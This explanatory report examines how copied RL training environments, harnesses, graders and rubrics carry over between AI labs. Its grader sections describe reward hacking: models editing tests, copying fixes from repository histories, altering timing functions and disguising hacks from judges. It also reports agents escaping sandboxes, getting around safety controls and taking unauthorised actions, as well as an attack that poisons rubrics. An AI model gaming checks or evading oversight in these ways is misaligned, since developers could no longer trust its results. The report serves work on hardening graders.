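Prompts and tool definitions are short text files, but small differences in them can affect training. *RLHarness* (2026) kept the model, training data and reward fixed, replaced a task's prompt with one developed for a related task, and continued training. Compared with training on the matching prompts, results were 3.75% and 7.75% lower on two map-reading tasks and 21.95% and 11.79% lower on two business tasks. The researchers moved prompts between tasks, not between labs, so they did not measure how much performance a second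 lab would lose.

The number of sandboxes a lab can run depends more on its own infrastructure than on the copied files. *MiMo-V2.6* uses 16 attempts at each of 1,568 prompts per training step, or about 25,000 rollouts. Qwen built an internal system called MegaFlow to run such rollouts on Alibaba's cloud, usually with the agent and the environment in neighbouring containers and the grader in another. A lab without a comparable system could read every copied task but train on them only slowly. DeepSeek found training on software engineering tasks slow when it developed R1.

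The difficulty record is the only layer that the second lab can't simply convert, because it describes how another lab's model performed. Tan and colleagues had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B attempt each task five times in a harness called OpenCode, and they revised any task on which at least three attempts earned full marks. Many of the remaining tasks might be too easy for a stronger model. Measuring 4,000 tasks again with 64 attempts each would take 256,000 rollouts, about as many as in ten of Xiaomi's training steps. A large lab could do that, or it could skip some of the measurement, since GRPO shows how many attempts pass on each task during training. But it would then waste compute on tasks that were too easy or too hard.

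### Shared interfaces

A common standard reduces the work of connecting environments to training systems. Connecting 20 environments to five training systems could take 100 separate connectors without a standard but only 25 with one, because each environment and each training system would need only a single connector.

OpenEnv's catalogue, *Environments*, shows how much existing work builders can convert in this way. It includes wrappers for the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2, a collection of browser environments, a calendar simulation and 1,000 synthetic tool-use environments. Another wrapper runs the whole OpenCode harness and can record the probability of each token the model produces. RL software uses these probabilities when it updates the model.

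Prime Intellect's verifiers library packages an environment as a Python project with its dependencies and versions. In a talk published by AI Engineer, Will Brown explains that the library has general classes for any multi-turn task and more specialised ones for command-line agents and for tasks in Harbor's format. One class can therefore load many tasks that follow Harbor's file layout. NVIDIA's NeMo Gym serves a similar purpose.

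The following simplified adapter connects a copied task in Harbor's layout to training software that expects Gym's `reset` and `step` commands:

```python
class CopiedTask:
    def __init__(self, folder):
        self.folder = folder

    def reset(self):
        self.box = start_container(self.folder / "environment")
        return (self.folder / "instruction.md").read_text()

    def step(self, action):
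        if action != "submit":
            return self.box.run(action), 0, False
        self.box.copy_in(self.folder / "tests")
        self.box.run("bash tests/test.sh")
        return "", self.box.read_reward(), True
```

`reset` starts the container and returns the prompt. Each call to `step` runs one command, or runs the tests if the model has submitted its work. The tests are not in the container until then, so the model cannot read them beforehand. `start_container` and the commands on `self.box` stand for the second lab's sandbox software. The code does not depend on the subject of the task, so the same few lines could serve thousands of tasks. A real adapter would also need to handle time limits, crashes and network settings.

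Standards help honest users most, but they also help a thief, who can use public documentation and existing adapters instead of working out a private format. A lab that uses its own format makes its environments a little harder for a thief to use, but it also has more work to do whenever it buys an environment from a vendor.

### The same tasks with a different base model

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned two small models, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B and Google's Gemma 4 E4B, on successful rollouts from the same 4,000 tasks. They tested each model on four benchmarks in two harnesses. Scores rose in all 16 comparisons, by 3.2 to 18.9 points, but the size of the gain depended on the model. In the OpenCode harness, Qwen gained 10.0 points on SkillsBench, a benchmark of practical tasks, while Gemma gained 3.2.

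Stronger models had produced the rollouts, so this experiment shows that the tasks suited both models for supervised fine-tuning, but not necessarily for RL. *CoTrace* (2026) provides some evidence on RL. It trained two sizes of Qwen3.5 on command-line tasks and tested them on 102 others. Fine-tuning on the model's own successful rollouts helped the 9-billion-parameter model solve six more tasks but did not help the 4-billion-parameter model, which had produced only two or three suitable rollouts per round. With RL, the larger model solved seven more tasks and the smaller one solved twelve more. Scores varied by about two tasks when the tests were repeated.

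A copied environment could therefore look useless to a lab that tried only fine-tuning and still be valuable for RL. But both models came from the same family, and the experiment alternated training with changes to the harness, so it is weak evidence of how a leading lab's suite would work with an unrelated model. In a simpler example, Brown reports that training Alibaba's Qwen3-4B in WikiSearch, an environment built by Prime Intellect, raised the model's score from about 55% to 89%. WikiSearch had no ties to Alibaba's private training stack, although Prime Intellect presumably chose this example because the training succeeded.

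### How much the harness changes a score

A harness can change a model's score on the same tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the model has to discover by playing. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for the same model with two harnesses. The Standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The model's best scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but at different settings for how much it reasons. At the setting that produced 99.9%, it scored 54.8% with the Standard harness.

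OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the likely cause in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old messages raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning kept, so the official harness differed from the model's training conditions. OpenAI has an interest in its models scoring well, but ARC Prize later found a large difference in its own tests.

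A second lab could make the same mistake with copied tasks. If the copied harness discarded information that the lab's model normally relies on, the tasks would look far too hard, and the lab might throw away good ones. Pass rates are useful only with a record of both the model and the harness used.

### Training in one harness and testing in another

Several experiments have also measured how far training ties a model to one harness. Tan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on rollouts from one of two harnesses, OpenCode or DeepAgents, and tested each resulting model in both. In each harness, the model trained on the other one achieved between 49% and 58% of the gain of the model trained on that harness. A model trained on rollouts from both came within three points of the model trained only on that harness, so a lab can avoid this loss if it knows in advance which harnesses it will use.

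*CoTrace* reports a worse case. It tested three versions of Qwen3.5-9B on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software repair tasks. It ran each version in an outside harness and in the harness it had paired with that version.

| Version | Outside harness | Paired harness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.7% | 37.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 24.7% | 35.0% |
| After RL | 36.7% | 41.0% |

In the outside harness, the fine-tuned model scored ten points lower than the original. It submitted no repair on 155 tasks, compared with 64 in its paired harness. The RL version stayed ahead in both harnesses. Fine-tuning may teach the model to imitate the exact steps of a rollout, including ones that make sense only with certain tools, while RL reinforces whatever leads to a pass. However, the RL version was barely better than the original on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in the baseline harness. Both the tasks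 and the harness had changed, so it is unclear which change reduced the gain.

Qwen found that mid-training on rollouts from one harness carried over only weakly to others. Rollouts from OpenHands, a harness specialised for software engineering, helped little in SWE-agent, while rollouts from SWE-agent helped moderately in OpenHands. In *Harness-S*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) moved their RL-trained model to two harnesses it had never used, Claude Code and OpenClaw. It still beat a model trained with ordinary GRPO, but it scored lower than in its original harness.

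This is another reason for a second lab to prefer copied environments to copied rollouts. With a copied environment, the lab's model can produce new rollouts in the lab's own harness, whereas a stored rollout contains the tool names, prompts and error messages of the harness that produced it. In one comparison from *CoTrace*, fine-tuning on 149 to 308 rollouts per round from several variant harnesses produced no accepted improvement, but fine-tuning on 30 to 50 from the matching harness did produce one. The two sets also differed in other ways, such as the number of examples per task.

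The lab could also copy the harness. *AutoSaddler* (2026) optimised a harness using Claude Opus 4.6 and then gave it unchanged to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, whose average score on an agent benchmark rose from 30.0% to 35.6%. In *HarnessNet* (2026), a harness developed with Qwen3.5-9B also helped two other models. One from Google's Gemma family reached 68.8% on a test of household tasks, and one fine-tuned from Qwen3.5-9B reached 49.5%. The fine-tuned model did not benefit more, even though it was more closely related to Qwen3.5-9B, so a lab would have to test a copied harness with its own model.

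A harness can also become less useful as a model learns. Before training, Zhang and colleagues could raise their smaller model's success within three attempts by 14.2 points by choosing a specialised harness for each task. After training, the advantage was only 0.8 points, apparently because the model had learned much of what the specialised harnesses provided.

*MiMo-V2.6* argues against training in harnesses made for customers, such as OpenAI's Codex, because they contain many instructions and safeguards that the reward does not measure, and their parts are hard to change separately. Xiaomi instead trained its model in many small harnesses with interchangeable prompts, tools and context management. A thief who obtained only a lab's commercial harness might therefore lack the harnesses the lab uses for training.

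### Tools that the model has not seen

Two projects with synthetic tools suggest that some of the skill a model learns in a suite of simulated programs carries over to other programs. Without this transfer, a suite would be of limited use. *Agent World Model* (2026) generated 1,000 environments with 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks, trained agents in them with RL, and reports improvements on three tool-use benchmarks outside the training environments. *SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used language models to generate and simulate 73,883 tools. Fine-tuning several sizes of Qwen3 on rollouts with these tools improved results on multiple benchmarks, including some with real online services. The paper claims only that the skill may transfer to some real environments.

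A lab could therefore benefit from another lab's simulated customer database even if its own users have a different one. It would probably get only part of the gain, since training on Surge's simulated office tasks helped much less on outside benchmarks than on Surge's own. These projects also give labs less reason to copy environments, except to get what synthetic tasks lack, such as realistic records and an expert's sense of good work.

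### Three cases, from most to least portable

Mathematics problems are the easiest to reuse. Most require no tools, as Barber and Denain point out, so a copy is just a file of questions and answers with a short checking program. A lab could start training within hours and would mainly need to adjust the prompt format and find out which problems suit its model.

A repository task needs a container, a harness and enough machines to run the tests. The grader is still ordinary code, and the second lab can take adapters and working examples from public tasks of the same kind. A lab that already trains coding agents might load the first tasks in hours, then spend some weeks fixing failures, handling network restrictions and measuring new pass rates.

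A cloned enterprise application is much harder to move. It may consist of several programs that have to start together, with accounts, documents and messages that must be reset to the same state before every attempt. Barber and Denain note that models can reach such applications through tool calls, browser commands or screenshots. A clone that offers only screenshots is useless to a base model that cannot process images. Open-ended tasks may also need a judge model, and if the second lab uses a different one, it has to compare the new scores with those of human experts. Getting such a suite to run could take weeks before the measurements begin. If the copy includes the application's source code and data generator, the lab could add the interface its model needs, but with only the finished software images it would have to use the clone as it is or rebuild parts of it.

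## Graders that resist reward hacking

A copied environment can run without errors in another lab's training system and still teach a model the wrong thing if its grader accepts bad work. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking (high scores without the intended work) as the most important quality of an environment, and one researcher called it "the minimum". Builders learn from each revision of a grader, but a copy of the environment includes only the lessons reflected in its code.

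### Why training finds the weaknesses

A grader that works well in a benchmark can fail in training, where the model makes many more attempts and each success makes it more likely to repeat the same approach. With GRPO, this effect is strongest on hard tasks. If 8 of 16 attempts pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of +1, but if only one passes, its advantage is about +3.87. When a task is too hard for the model to solve honestly, the one that passes may well be a shortcut.

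Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, followed this process at the Chinese company Tencent. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 256 coding tasks with known weaknesses. Almost nothing changed for 50 steps. Hacking then rose sharply around step 72, and about 66% of attempts were hacks in the last ten of the 160 steps. On 120 other tasks with similar weaknesses, the trained model hacked 83% of the time, while the share of tasks it genuinely solved within eight attempts fell slightly, from 24.2% to 21.7%. To anyone watching only the reward, the model would have seemed to be improving rapidly. The model had seen 3,000 examples of hacking before RL began, so an ordinary run might take longer to reach this point.

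### Four kinds of fault

Some tests check too little. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes a program with a security option that was supposed to reject untrusted arguments but rejected only the two that the tests tried. Rajan also used models to review 384 rewarded attempts at tasks from *SWE-rebench V2* and judged nine of them to be wrong. In two of the nine, the tests covered only unrelated changes from the same pull request, so a model could ignore the reported bug and still get the full reward.

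In other tasks, the model can find the answer in the environment. A code repository may contain later commits that include the fix. According to The Decoder, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

A model may also be able to change something the grader relies on, such as the test files. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) explains that KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast GPU programs, measured speed with a clock function that the submitted program could alter.

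Finally, a grader can reject correct work. This is not reward hacking, but it also distorts training, because the model learns to avoid good solutions or to guess what the tests check for. Builders often cause this fault when they make tests stricter to prevent hacking.

### Two audits by OpenAI

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports how many faults the benchmark's original reviewers missed. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported.

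OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it reviewed. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution did not need. One task is to produce better diagrams from Python code, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked features missing from the description. For one of these tasks, the pull request fixed three bugs but the description covered only one. The remaining 5.1% had other problems. OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because a model struggled with them, so the 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

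Such faults can reward memory instead of skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model recalled it in its reasoning from the software's release notes.

OpenAI then recommended SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after a similar audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an automated filter that marked 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspect. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, found 200 of these broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A second review, by five engineers per task, found 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. Both reviews covered only the suspect tasks, so they could not find broken tasks that the filter had missed. The engineers named tests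 that check too little as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

The maintainers later repaired or retired 480 tasks, which took engineers 404 hours, or about 50 minutes per task. Rajan tested 100 tasks from the repaired version by having Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to cheat, once with the tests hidden and once with them visible. It succeeded on 23, through faults the engineers had not found. For each of these tasks, Rajan produced another test that the reference solution passes and the cheating solution fails, so the faults were repairable.

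### Faults in production training

Labs' private environments have faults too. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports that Anthropic froze changes to its production environments for about a month in April. Anthropic's review flagged more than 10% of them for reward hacking, broken tasks or misconfiguration. Someone who had copied the suite before the review would have received the faulty environments too, with no list identifying them.

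Bad graders can affect more than the skill a task is meant to teach. According to Rajan's summary, Anthropic's November 2025 study found that reward hacking learned in production coding environments generalises to broader misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developers' intentions. In later work described by eSecurity Planet, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments known to be hackable. In simulations, this model was more likely than production models to try to escape its sandbox, attack infrastructure and get around safety controls. The experiment used only bad environments, so it does not show how much harm a small share of them does in a normal run.

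Anthropic and OpenAI have both named their RL environments as one source of the unauthorised actions their agents took in 2026, according to Fortune (2026). Axios reports in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) that Anthropic stopped using higher-risk environments on unreleased models for several weeks after its incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and METR concluded in an August 2026 report that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

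### The repair cycle

Builders start with trial runs, in which a model attempts the task normally and then tries to pass without solving it. Zhong, Segal and colleagues gave three leading models 1,968 command-line tasks and told them to look for shortcuts, without showing them the graders. The models found at least one shortcut in 323 of the tasks, or 16%. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by an overlapping team, reports the same number of successful hacks, 3,632, but counts 409 vulnerable tasks out of 1,860, so the rate is approximate.

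Somebody then has to read the transcripts, because a model that tries to cheat may solve the task by accident. When Rajan did not show the attacking model the reference solution, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the correct fix. Judge models can do some of this reading, but they miss a lot of cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed tests to contradict the task description, so that a model could pass only by cheating. Judge models detected 86–89% of the cheating on short programming problems but only 42–65% in larger projects. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids this problem by planting weaknesses so that software can reliably detect when a model exploits them. This measures how readily a model cheats, but it cannot reveal a fault that the builder doesn't know about.

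A blind solve tests for the opposite fault, a grader that rejects good solutions. A person, or sometimes a fresh copy of a model, attempts the task without seeing the reference solution or the grader. In one of Zeng and colleagues' tasks, a proposed repair accepted all 11 known solutions but would have rejected a new one that needed an extra file. The blind solve revealed the error before the repair took effect.

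Builders can also restrict the model's access to the tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero but made the models worse at the original tasks. Read-only access restored that performance, but a model could still write code that worked only for the cases it had read. Builders can go further by running the grader in a separate container and copying in only the files it needs to check.

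The prompt can also reduce reward hacking. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of one set of impossible repository tasks, even though its instructions told it not to change the tests. When the researchers let it stop and report a faulty task, the rate fell to 9%. The same option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A lab that rewrites copied prompts to suit its own model could remove this option without realising that it was there to reduce cheating.

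### One task through several repairs

Zeng and colleagues give a detailed history of one task that requires fixing a calculation in Astropy, a Python library for astronomy. One model attacked the grader, another repaired it, and the first then attacked the repaired version. Grading had moved to a separate container before the first repair.

| What passed without a real fix | What the repair added | What a copier would see |
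|---|---|---|
| Submitted tests that replaced the real ones | The grader brings its own tests and accepts only the file that should contain the fix | The new tests and a short list of accepted files |
| Code that disabled a library's function for comparing results | A separate comparison function | Probably nothing, since the next repair replaced it |
| Code that changed the new comparison function | Comparisons written directly into each test | Repetitive code with no obvious purpose |
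| Invented answers, skipped tests and early exits | An independent check of the answers, and a requirement that every test runs | Both checks |

Claude Opus 5 failed to cheat the final version of the grader in three attempts, even after reading its source code. It cheated in all three attempts against a grader that the researchers had repaired only once, based on a collection of earlier attacks.

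Someone who copied the grader would get all the protection in the final version, but not necessarily the reasons for it. Without those reasons, an engineer might combine the repetitive comparisons into one shared function and bring back the weakness that the third repair removed. The grader file also leaves out the failed repairs, the blind solves and the stored solutions that each repair had to accept. These are usually files too, but they may be kept elsewhere.

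### Repair during training

Even a careful builder cannot try everything a model will try during training, so labs also monitor the run. Lu and colleagues compared several ways of responding to suspected hacks. The table shows the share of hacks over the whole run and the share of 120 held-out tasks the trained model could really solve within eight attempts.

| Response | Hacks during training | Held-out tasks solved |
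|---|---|---|
| None | 36.9% | 21.7% |
| Penalise attempts that a judge model flags after reading the reasoning and code | 39.6% | 24.2% |
| Remove tasks with flagged attempts | 44.6% | 21.7% |
| Penalise attempts that automatic checks flag | 0.14% | 38.3% |
| Exclude those attempts from training | 0.23% | 40.0% |
| Repair the grader and similar ones | 0.06% | 46.7% |

Penalising what the judge model flagged taught the model being trained to disguise its hacks, and after step 67 the judge caught fewer than 1% of them. The method that removed tasks had only five of the 256 left by step 55. The last three methods used the same automatic checks, which are based on what the code does, such as whether it changes a test, and not on the model's explanation.

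In the repair method, a flagged attempt keeps its reward, so training doesn't immediately push the model to hide what it did. Another model then proposes a repair. Software accepts the repair only if the task description stays the same, the hack now fails, and known good solutions still pass. Training then continues on the repaired version.

The automatic checks accounted for most of the reduction in hacking, since all three methods that used them kept it below 0.3%. Repairing the graders helped the model learn more. It solved 56 held-out tasks, compared with 48 when training excluded the flagged attempts. The difference is modest and comes from one small model, but if it holds for larger ones, a lab that can repair graders during a run gets more from the same tasks than one that only copied them.

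Models still make many mistakes when they write repairs. In Rajan's experiment, 65 of 105 model-written tests failed on the reference solution, so they would have rejected correct work. A judge model reported seven tasks as repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. A later version of the process ran each new test on both the reference solution and the wrong fix, and produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a public training set. Running the tests therefore replaces much of the expert judgement, but only where software can check the result.

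### Against a stronger or different model

A grader can look secure only because the model attacking it was weak. Rajan had two models attack the same 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4 found solutions that the grader accepted but that behaved differently from the reference solution in 22.4% of tasks, and the newer Sonnet 5.5 did so in 57.8%. Some of these solutions may be valid alternatives. The rates were 8.2% and 21.8% when counting only differences on cases that the issue describes. Both models saw part of the reference solution, which a model in training would not see.

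Hardening a grader against a weaker model also helps against a stronger one. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna to repair the graders of 102 tasks, then tested them with stronger models. Claude Opus 5 initially cheated successfully in 69.9% of attempts without access to the source code. Isolation reduced this to 30.1%, and up to 15 rounds of repair reduced it to 12.1%. The share of honest attempts that passed fell only slightly, from 93.1% to 91.2%.

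However, when Opus 5 could read the graders' source code, it still succeeded in 63.1% of attempts after all the repairs, down from 99.3% before them. Much of a hardened grader's strength therefore depends on secrecy. A thief could preserve that secrecy by keeping the files out of its own model's reach. If the files became public, later models might learn them in pretraining, as earlier models did with SWE-bench solutions, which would weaken the graders for everyone, including the lab that wrote them.

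Repairs to a grader can also fail to stop attacks by a different company's model. In one experiment on KernelBench by Zhong, Segal and colleagues, a simple version of their method reduced the success rate of attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro from 76% to 20%, but Claude Opus 4.7's rate stayed at 61%. The full method, in which the attacking model could read the grader and repairs spread between tasks, reduced both rates to zero. The test used only one task and 49 attacks by each model, but it suggests that a grader hardened against one lab's model could still be vulnerable to another's.

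Some faults remain no matter how many attacks the builder runs. Zhong, Segal and colleagues describe a task that requires secure deletion of a file. Inside the container, secure and ordinary deletion leave the same visible result, so no grader there can distinguish them. Rajan examined a set of scientific tasks. A model attacked 61 of them and never succeeded, but when Rajan deliberately corrupted the reference answers for 40 tasks, five graders accepted clearly wrong results. One of the five checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table.

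Stricter graders can also reject more good work. On 77 command-line tasks, repairs by Zhong, Segal and colleagues reduced unguided cheating by a stronger model from 39% to 17% of attempts, but the share of honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. On KernelBench, the model repairing the grader blocked the standard way of submitting a program because the reference solution never used it. The final grader rejected every honest attempt until the researchers relaxed that defence.

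### What the files preserve

Hardening puts a lot of knowledge into the grader's files. In the KernelBench experiment, the grader for one task ended up with defences first developed for 13 other tasks and none developed for its own. Someone who copied that one grader would benefit from the work done on all 13. The software for the repair process is public, so they could also continue hardening the grader against their own model.

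A lab that copied Anthropic's environments and graders would still need people to decide which solutions count as correct. When Rajan had two models review 169 accepted coding solutions that differed from the reference, the models agreed on whether a solution was wrong only 79% of the time. There may be no test to settle such disagreements in office work, where a judge model often does the grading and a model in training can learn to exploit it. Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and it is still fixing and removing environments. The other lab would have to do the same without the people who wrote the graders, who work for Anthropic.

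## Rubrics and judge models as rewards

For work that no program can test, such as a slide deck or a piece of medical advice, a judge model decides which of a rubric's weighted criteria an attempt meets. Faults can have negative weights. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, give the usual formula:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met / sum of the positive weights

An attempt that meets every positive criterion and commits none of the listed faults scores 1. With a single criterion that a program can check, the formula gives the ordinary pass-or-fail reward.

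### A clinical rubric

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with severe metabolic acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150 because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The table applies a slightly shortened version of the rubric to a careful answer and to one that recommends the full 780.

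| Criterion | Weight | Careful answer | Full-dose answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula (base deficit × body weight × 0.3) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then notes the safer dose | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 3 | 3 | 3 |
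| Says that the base deficit calls for cautious treatment | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Gives the full dose without mentioning the risks | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Reward | | 22/22 = 1 | 7/22 ≈ 0.32 |

The fourth criterion contains two requirements. A judge that gave credit for the calculation alone would raise the dangerous answer's score to 10/22, or about 0.45. Tkachenko and colleagues therefore tell rubric writers to test only one requirement per criterion.

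The published rubric is about 1,300 bytes long. Experts can spend a working day writing a rubric of that length. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubric research, reports that one benchmark needed more than 2,800 hours of human work for about 2,600 criteria. At that rate, this rubric's seven criteria would take about seven and a half hours. But GPT-4o wrote them from the reference answer, presumably within seconds.

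### What training on rubrics achieves

HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, is the largest public source of expert criteria in medicine. According to Chen and colleagues, 262 physicians wrote its 48,562 criteria. Each criterion carries a positive or negative number of points (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025).

Gunjal and colleagues used HealthBench to compare several kinds of reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 3,500 of the conversations and tested it on 1,000 others, using the physicians' criteria.

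| Training signal | Score |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers to imitate | 20.4% |
| Judge's mark out of ten | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark out of ten, given a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Gunjal and colleagues consider the last two results comparable. The weights made little difference. In a separate comparison, rubrics without importance labels gave 38.8%, compared with 37.2% for complete rubrics and 34.9% for rubrics with only the essential criteria. Most of the value therefore seems to come from the list of criteria. A fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness, did worse than criteria written for each question.

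In their main experiments, the best version improved on using a judge's plain mark as the reward by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. In this version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single mark out of ten, rather than using the formula above. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so some of the HealthBench gain may reflect that model's preferences. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because its questions are multiple-choice.

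Tkachenko and colleagues, who work at the data vendor Handshake AI, trained Qwen3.5-9B with automatically written rubrics on 1,204 HealthBench prompts. Its score on 500 other prompts, graded with HealthBench's physician-written criteria, rose by 20.5%. It also beat a copy trained with rubrics from a competing generator, and it stayed ahead when two other judge models graded the same answers. They did not train a copy with the physicians' rubrics, so the experiment does not show whether those would have worked better.

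Rubric training can also improve a model using only a few hundred prompts. *Autorubric* (2026) used 402 prompts, with about seven expert-approved criteria each, to train a 4-billion-parameter model. The average validation score rose from 0.756 to 0.795, and answers became a third shorter, so the gain did not come from padding. The researchers used the same validation prompts to choose the best version of the model, which probably slightly overstates the gain.

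### What a copy contains and what it lacks

Rubrics are the easiest graders to copy. If HealthBench's criteria are about as long as the seven above, all 48,562 would fit into roughly nine megabytes. They need no container, and a person can read them to see what the lab wants from its model. Good rubrics are also self-contained. *QUBRIC* (2026) forbids its rubric-writing model from writing criteria that depend on the grader's own knowledge, so every fact needed for grading has to be in the text. This makes grading easier, but it also gives the expert's facts to anyone who copies the rubric.

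The prompts that go with the rubrics may be in another file. For simple questions, a model could often write a usable replacement prompt from the rubric. The bicarbonate rubric, for example, already mentions the treatment, the time limit and the patient's weight. But a rubric for a legal task that refers to dozens of emails and contracts would be of little use without those documents.

A copy may also lack the judge model and its instructions. Tkachenko and colleagues show the judge one criterion and the answer, without the original question, and repeat each check three times. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has the judge mark all criteria in a single call. The same rubric can therefore produce different rewards in two labs. Gunjal and colleagues trained models with rubrics and different judges, and the models scored between 0.250 and 0.279. A weaker judge therefore lowered the score by at most about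 three percentage points, which is a small loss, but they trained only a small model on medical questions.

To check a replacement judge, a lab needs answers that experts have already marked. *RubriX* (2026) tests judges against 29,511 physician judgments of whether answers met HealthBench criteria, each involving two to five physicians. HealthBench's judgments are available to researchers, but the expert judgments for a private suite may not be stored with its rubrics.

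Rubrics from an unreliable source may also have been altered. Chen and colleagues describe an attack in which small, natural-looking edits to a rubric reduced a judge's accuracy in a chosen area by up to 27.9%, while its benchmark results stayed about the same. A model trained on that judge's preferences keeps the resulting bias even if the lab later replaces the rubric.

### Judges that prefer the wrong answer

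Judge models tend to favour answers that are long, neatly formatted or confident. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,147 pairs of answers, many of them chosen because the worse answer looked better in one of these ways. Some of the worse answers were at least 1.5 times as long as the better ones. Without a rubric, seven judge models picked the better answer in only 39–57% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Judges normally do better than this, because these pairs are much harder than average. But RL can produce the same difficulty, because it pushes a model towards whatever style its judge overrates.

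The same judges were right 73–85% of the time when they used criteria that people had written from the instruction alone. A good rubric thus prevents many of these errors, though judges still misapply correct criteria. In one case, the rubric required a complete replacement for a piece of code. The judge noted that one answer lacked this but chose it anyway because its explanation was better.

A bad rubric can be worse than none. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which rubrics written by a model without further checks lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on another benchmark from 55.6% to 42.9%.

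Experts also disagree with each other, which limits how accurate any judge can be. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three frontier models scored 79–81 out of 100 for agreement with human graders on single criteria in medicine and science, which is about how well human graders agree with each other. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the human-written answers supplied with HealthBench did not score highly under its own criteria. Either the physicians had different ideas of a good answer, or their criteria asked for more than a physician would normally write.

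A list of criteria may miss most of what makes a legal answer good. In an experiment described by Chen and colleagues, rubric scores for legal answers had a correlation of only 0.150 with the answers' quality ranking, compared with 0.908 for comparing the answers in pairs. This is strong evidence that lawyers can recognise quality they do not manage to write down. If the result holds for other legal tasks, a copied legal rubric would contain only a small part of the expert's judgement.

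GRPO can magnify small errors by the judge. Suppose 16 answers to the bicarbonate question are equally good, and the judge wrongly denies one of them the three points for using the patient's data. That answer gets 19/22 and the others get 1. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the misjudged answer has an advantage of about −3.87, the same as if it had scored zero.

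### Learning to please the judge

A judge's random errors partly cancel out over many attempts, but its consistent biases do not. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. The biases include a preference for wordiness, flattery and assurances that the answer is good. In these terms, reward hacking means that training increases the bias part of the score while true quality stays the same or falls.

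Nobody can observe true quality directly, so researchers use a stronger judge as a substitute. *Rubric Dropout* grades the model every 20 training steps with both the judge used in training and a stronger one from a different model family. It also tracks the share of criteria that the training judge marks as met but the stronger one rejects. If the training judge were always slightly generous, the gap between the two scores would stay constant. If its scores rise while the stronger judge's fall, the model is learning to raise the training judge's scores without improving its answers. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* uses a stricter check, which counts a criterion as met only if frontier models from three companies all agree that it is.

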